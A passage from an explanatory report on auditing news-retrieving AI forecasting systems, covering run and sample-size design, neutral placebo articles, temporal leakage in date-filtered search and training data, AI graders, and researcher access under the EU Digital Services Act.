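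The five-run design assumes that half of the variance in the shifts comes from random variation between runs, which averaging reduces. It takes 500 forecasts, while running 200 questions once per version takes 400 and gives a narrower interval. Once a few repeated runs have shown how large the random variation is, adding questions is therefore a better use of forecasts than repeating more runs.

The 40 events supply 200 forecasts per version, but forecasts about the same event tend to shift together. If their correlation is 0.5, the 200 forecasts are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, by the formula used for overlapping news reports. The last design loses precision because differences between the questions no longer cancel out. It assumes that forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.30.

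The average shift can be near zero even when individual forecasts change a lot. For example, hiding outlets' names might raise half the forecasts and lower the other half. Averaging the sizes of the shifts, ignoring direction, would reveal this, but random variation alone makes that average positive. Under the same assumption about variance, two identical runs would differ by about 0.11 on a typical question. If hiding the names also changes forecasts by about 0.11, the names probably had no effect.

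An interval that includes zero doesn't prove a change is harmless either. With 50 questions, the interval above also includes a shift of 0.10. To show that the true shift is below 0.02, an auditor would need at least 385 questions, even if the measured shift were exactly zero. Testing all seven changes also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of them has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Using 2.69 in place of 1.96 to compute the intervals lowers this to about 5%.

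Brier scores need the same treatment. In Alur and colleagues' live test, their system scored slightly better than the market price (0.1111), but 64 markets were too few to tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between two settings. The middle 95% of these differences forms the interval. But each model forecast each question only once per setting, so random variation may explain some of the 11 questions on which retrieval seemed to mislead. Averaging over eight models reduces that risk.

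### Neutral articles as a placebo

The placebo rerun separates the effect of the articles' content from the effect of adding more text about the subject. If genuine articles raise the average forecast by 0.05 and the same number of neutral ones raise it by 0.03, only about 0.02 of the increase comes from the content.

Neutral articles are hard to write, as Lu and Zhang's article about Tether showed, so genuine news reports may work better. For the merger, the auditor could use reports about the two companies that are unrelated to the deal, such as a sponsorship agreement or a new head office. Raters who don't know whether the merger went through should judge which outcome, if any, each article suggests, and the auditor should keep only the articles that most raters call neutral. The placebo articles should match the real ones in number and length.

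### Later information in old questions

Many researchers have relied on a search engine's date filter to keep later pages out of tests on old questions. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested the filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). They collected about 100 pages per question with Google's filter set to the day the question opened, and a language model graded each page for information from after that day.

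For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. The later information got in by four routes:

- **Updated pages.** A database of missile launches first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- **Related articles.** A 2016 article had a link beside it about a North Korean missile test in December 2023.
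- **Wrong dates.** A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Leaked information made the forecasts much more accurate. On 93 questions, the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that contained major clues or the answer. An ordinary backtest would gain less from leaks, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which the search had found an answer-revealing page, and they gave the model only leaky pages in the last condition. But if only 41% of questions gained by the same amount, the average score would still improve by about 0.055, compared with the 0.020 improvement that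 GPT-4 got from genuine news in Halawi and colleagues' test.

Screening each page helps if the screener isn't given the outcome. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine* is given both the question and the outcome, and Wang and colleagues report that it withheld a legitimate award forecast because it matched the outcome. Their own reviewing model is given neither, and it withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. When it rechecked 3,087 pages with more effort, it found later information in 14 that it had first let through.

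Screening can't restore what a page said before someone updated it. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original version might have misled the forecaster, so discarding the page can make the system look better than it was. They also describe leaks that don't depend on the text of any page:

- **The question itself.** Someone asked in 2025 to forecast whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could infer the answer from the fact that the question had already resolved, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions had resolved early in a similar way. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible outcome could be known by now.
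- **The ranking.** A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent places to the city's virology institute, which became famous only later. A simple keyword search over old documents avoids most of this.
- **Human forecasts.** A search may return a prediction market's price, which the system can copy.

The model's training data can also contain the outcome. Official cutoff dates are approximate, so Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff. Many auditors check for memorized outcomes by comparing scores before and after the cutoff, but *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, probably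 because they knew more about the period just before those events.

Even a partial memory of the outcome distorts the score. Suppose that, without any memory, a model would give an event that happened a probability of 0.4, for a score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score drops to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in errors at a known cutoff, or comparing the model with another whose training ended before any of the outcomes occurred. They tested these methods on models in which they had planted leaks and on a matching model without leaks. An auditor can test a page screener similarly by slipping in pages that contain later information and counting how many it catches.

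### Labels, graders and explanations

Many audits label each article with the political rating of the outlet that published it. This is quick, but the label can be wrong for individual articles, since a left-leaning newspaper may print a neutral agency report and a centrist one may print a partisan column. Before relying on outlet ratings, the auditor should have people label about a hundred articles with the outlet names removed and check how often their labels match the ratings.

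An AI grader may share the faults of the system it grades. González and Díaz used one model, Mistral Small 4, both to write the answers and to judge whether the documents supported them. El Lahib and colleagues also used one model to find leaks and make forecasts. If the model misread a clue when grading, it probably misread it when forecasting too, so a stronger forecaster might find more clues in the pages labelled clean. They recommend graders from a different model family.

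A different grader's results still need to be checked by hand. Alur and colleagues read 502 search records that a model had screened for later information. The model had caught 16 leaks, missed 9, and raised 65 false alarms. Removing every flagged response changed the system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. The leaks the model caught therefore seem to have had little effect on the score, but this test doesn't measure the effect of the ones it missed.

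Citations and explanations are also poor evidence of what influenced a forecast. A model may read ten pages and cite three, and in the GroupQA test a model usually failed to identify the paragraph whose removal would change its answer most. To measure a document's influence, the auditor should remove it and run the forecast again, several times if random variation is large.

### What outsiders can test

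People outside the company can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly, reword them, and record the answers and citations, which is how the audits of news citations worked. Some products also show their search queries, or let paying customers turn search off or supply other documents. Outsiders usually can't see the full list of results, the articles the filter dropped or the summaries, so they can't do three of the reruns (all documents, unfiltered and full text).

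Rebuilding a system from its published description solves part of this problem. *One Fabrication Is Enough* used such a reconstruction of the AIA Forecaster, although one of the researchers, Bradly Stadie, had also worked on the original. A reconstruction can expose faults in the design, but not in a private news collection or an unpublished prompt.

European law will soon make some of these products more open to scrutiny. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to elections.

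*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. OpenAI will also have to pay for independent audits. Any qualifying researcher will have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which would include citations but probably not the pages ChatGPT read and didn't cite. Officially vetted researchers can request internal data, which might include search logs, to study systemic risk. It is not yet clear how much of the pipeline OpenAI would have to disclose, or whether the duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

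Vetted access has existed for other large services since 29 October 2025, under rules that also protect companies' interests (European Commission, *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms*, 2025). It has started slowly. By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Most concerned social media, but one of the earliest requests came from AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that wants to know how many people still visit websites after Google shows them an AI summary.

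Companies already under these rules publish risk assessments and audit reports every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their outlet has built a searchable library of them. None of this helps a company that buys a forecasting tool for its own use, since vetted access is for non-commercial research. The purchase contract should give such a buyer access to the logs and the right to run the tool on frozen documents.

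### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Stage probably at fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| "All documents" improves the score, and the search never found the decisive articles | Index or queries | Search for a missing article by its exact title |
| The search found a decisive article, but the model never received it | Relevance filter or ranking | Restore that article alone and rerun |
| Full text improves the score | Summarizing | Add copied sentences to the summaries |
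| Hiding names moves forecasts more than identical runs differ | Source preference | Swap the names, then compare the preference with the outlets' records for accuracy |
| Rewrites of one report raise the forecast | Combining sources | Merge reports by origin and rerun |
| Placebo articles raise the forecast | Judging | Supply a sourced base rate and repeat the placebo test |
| Identical runs differ widely | Search or judging | Replay one run's documents; if forecasts still differ, the judging is unstable |
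| Old questions score much better than live ones | Leakage in the audit | Rerun the old questions on a frozen archive |
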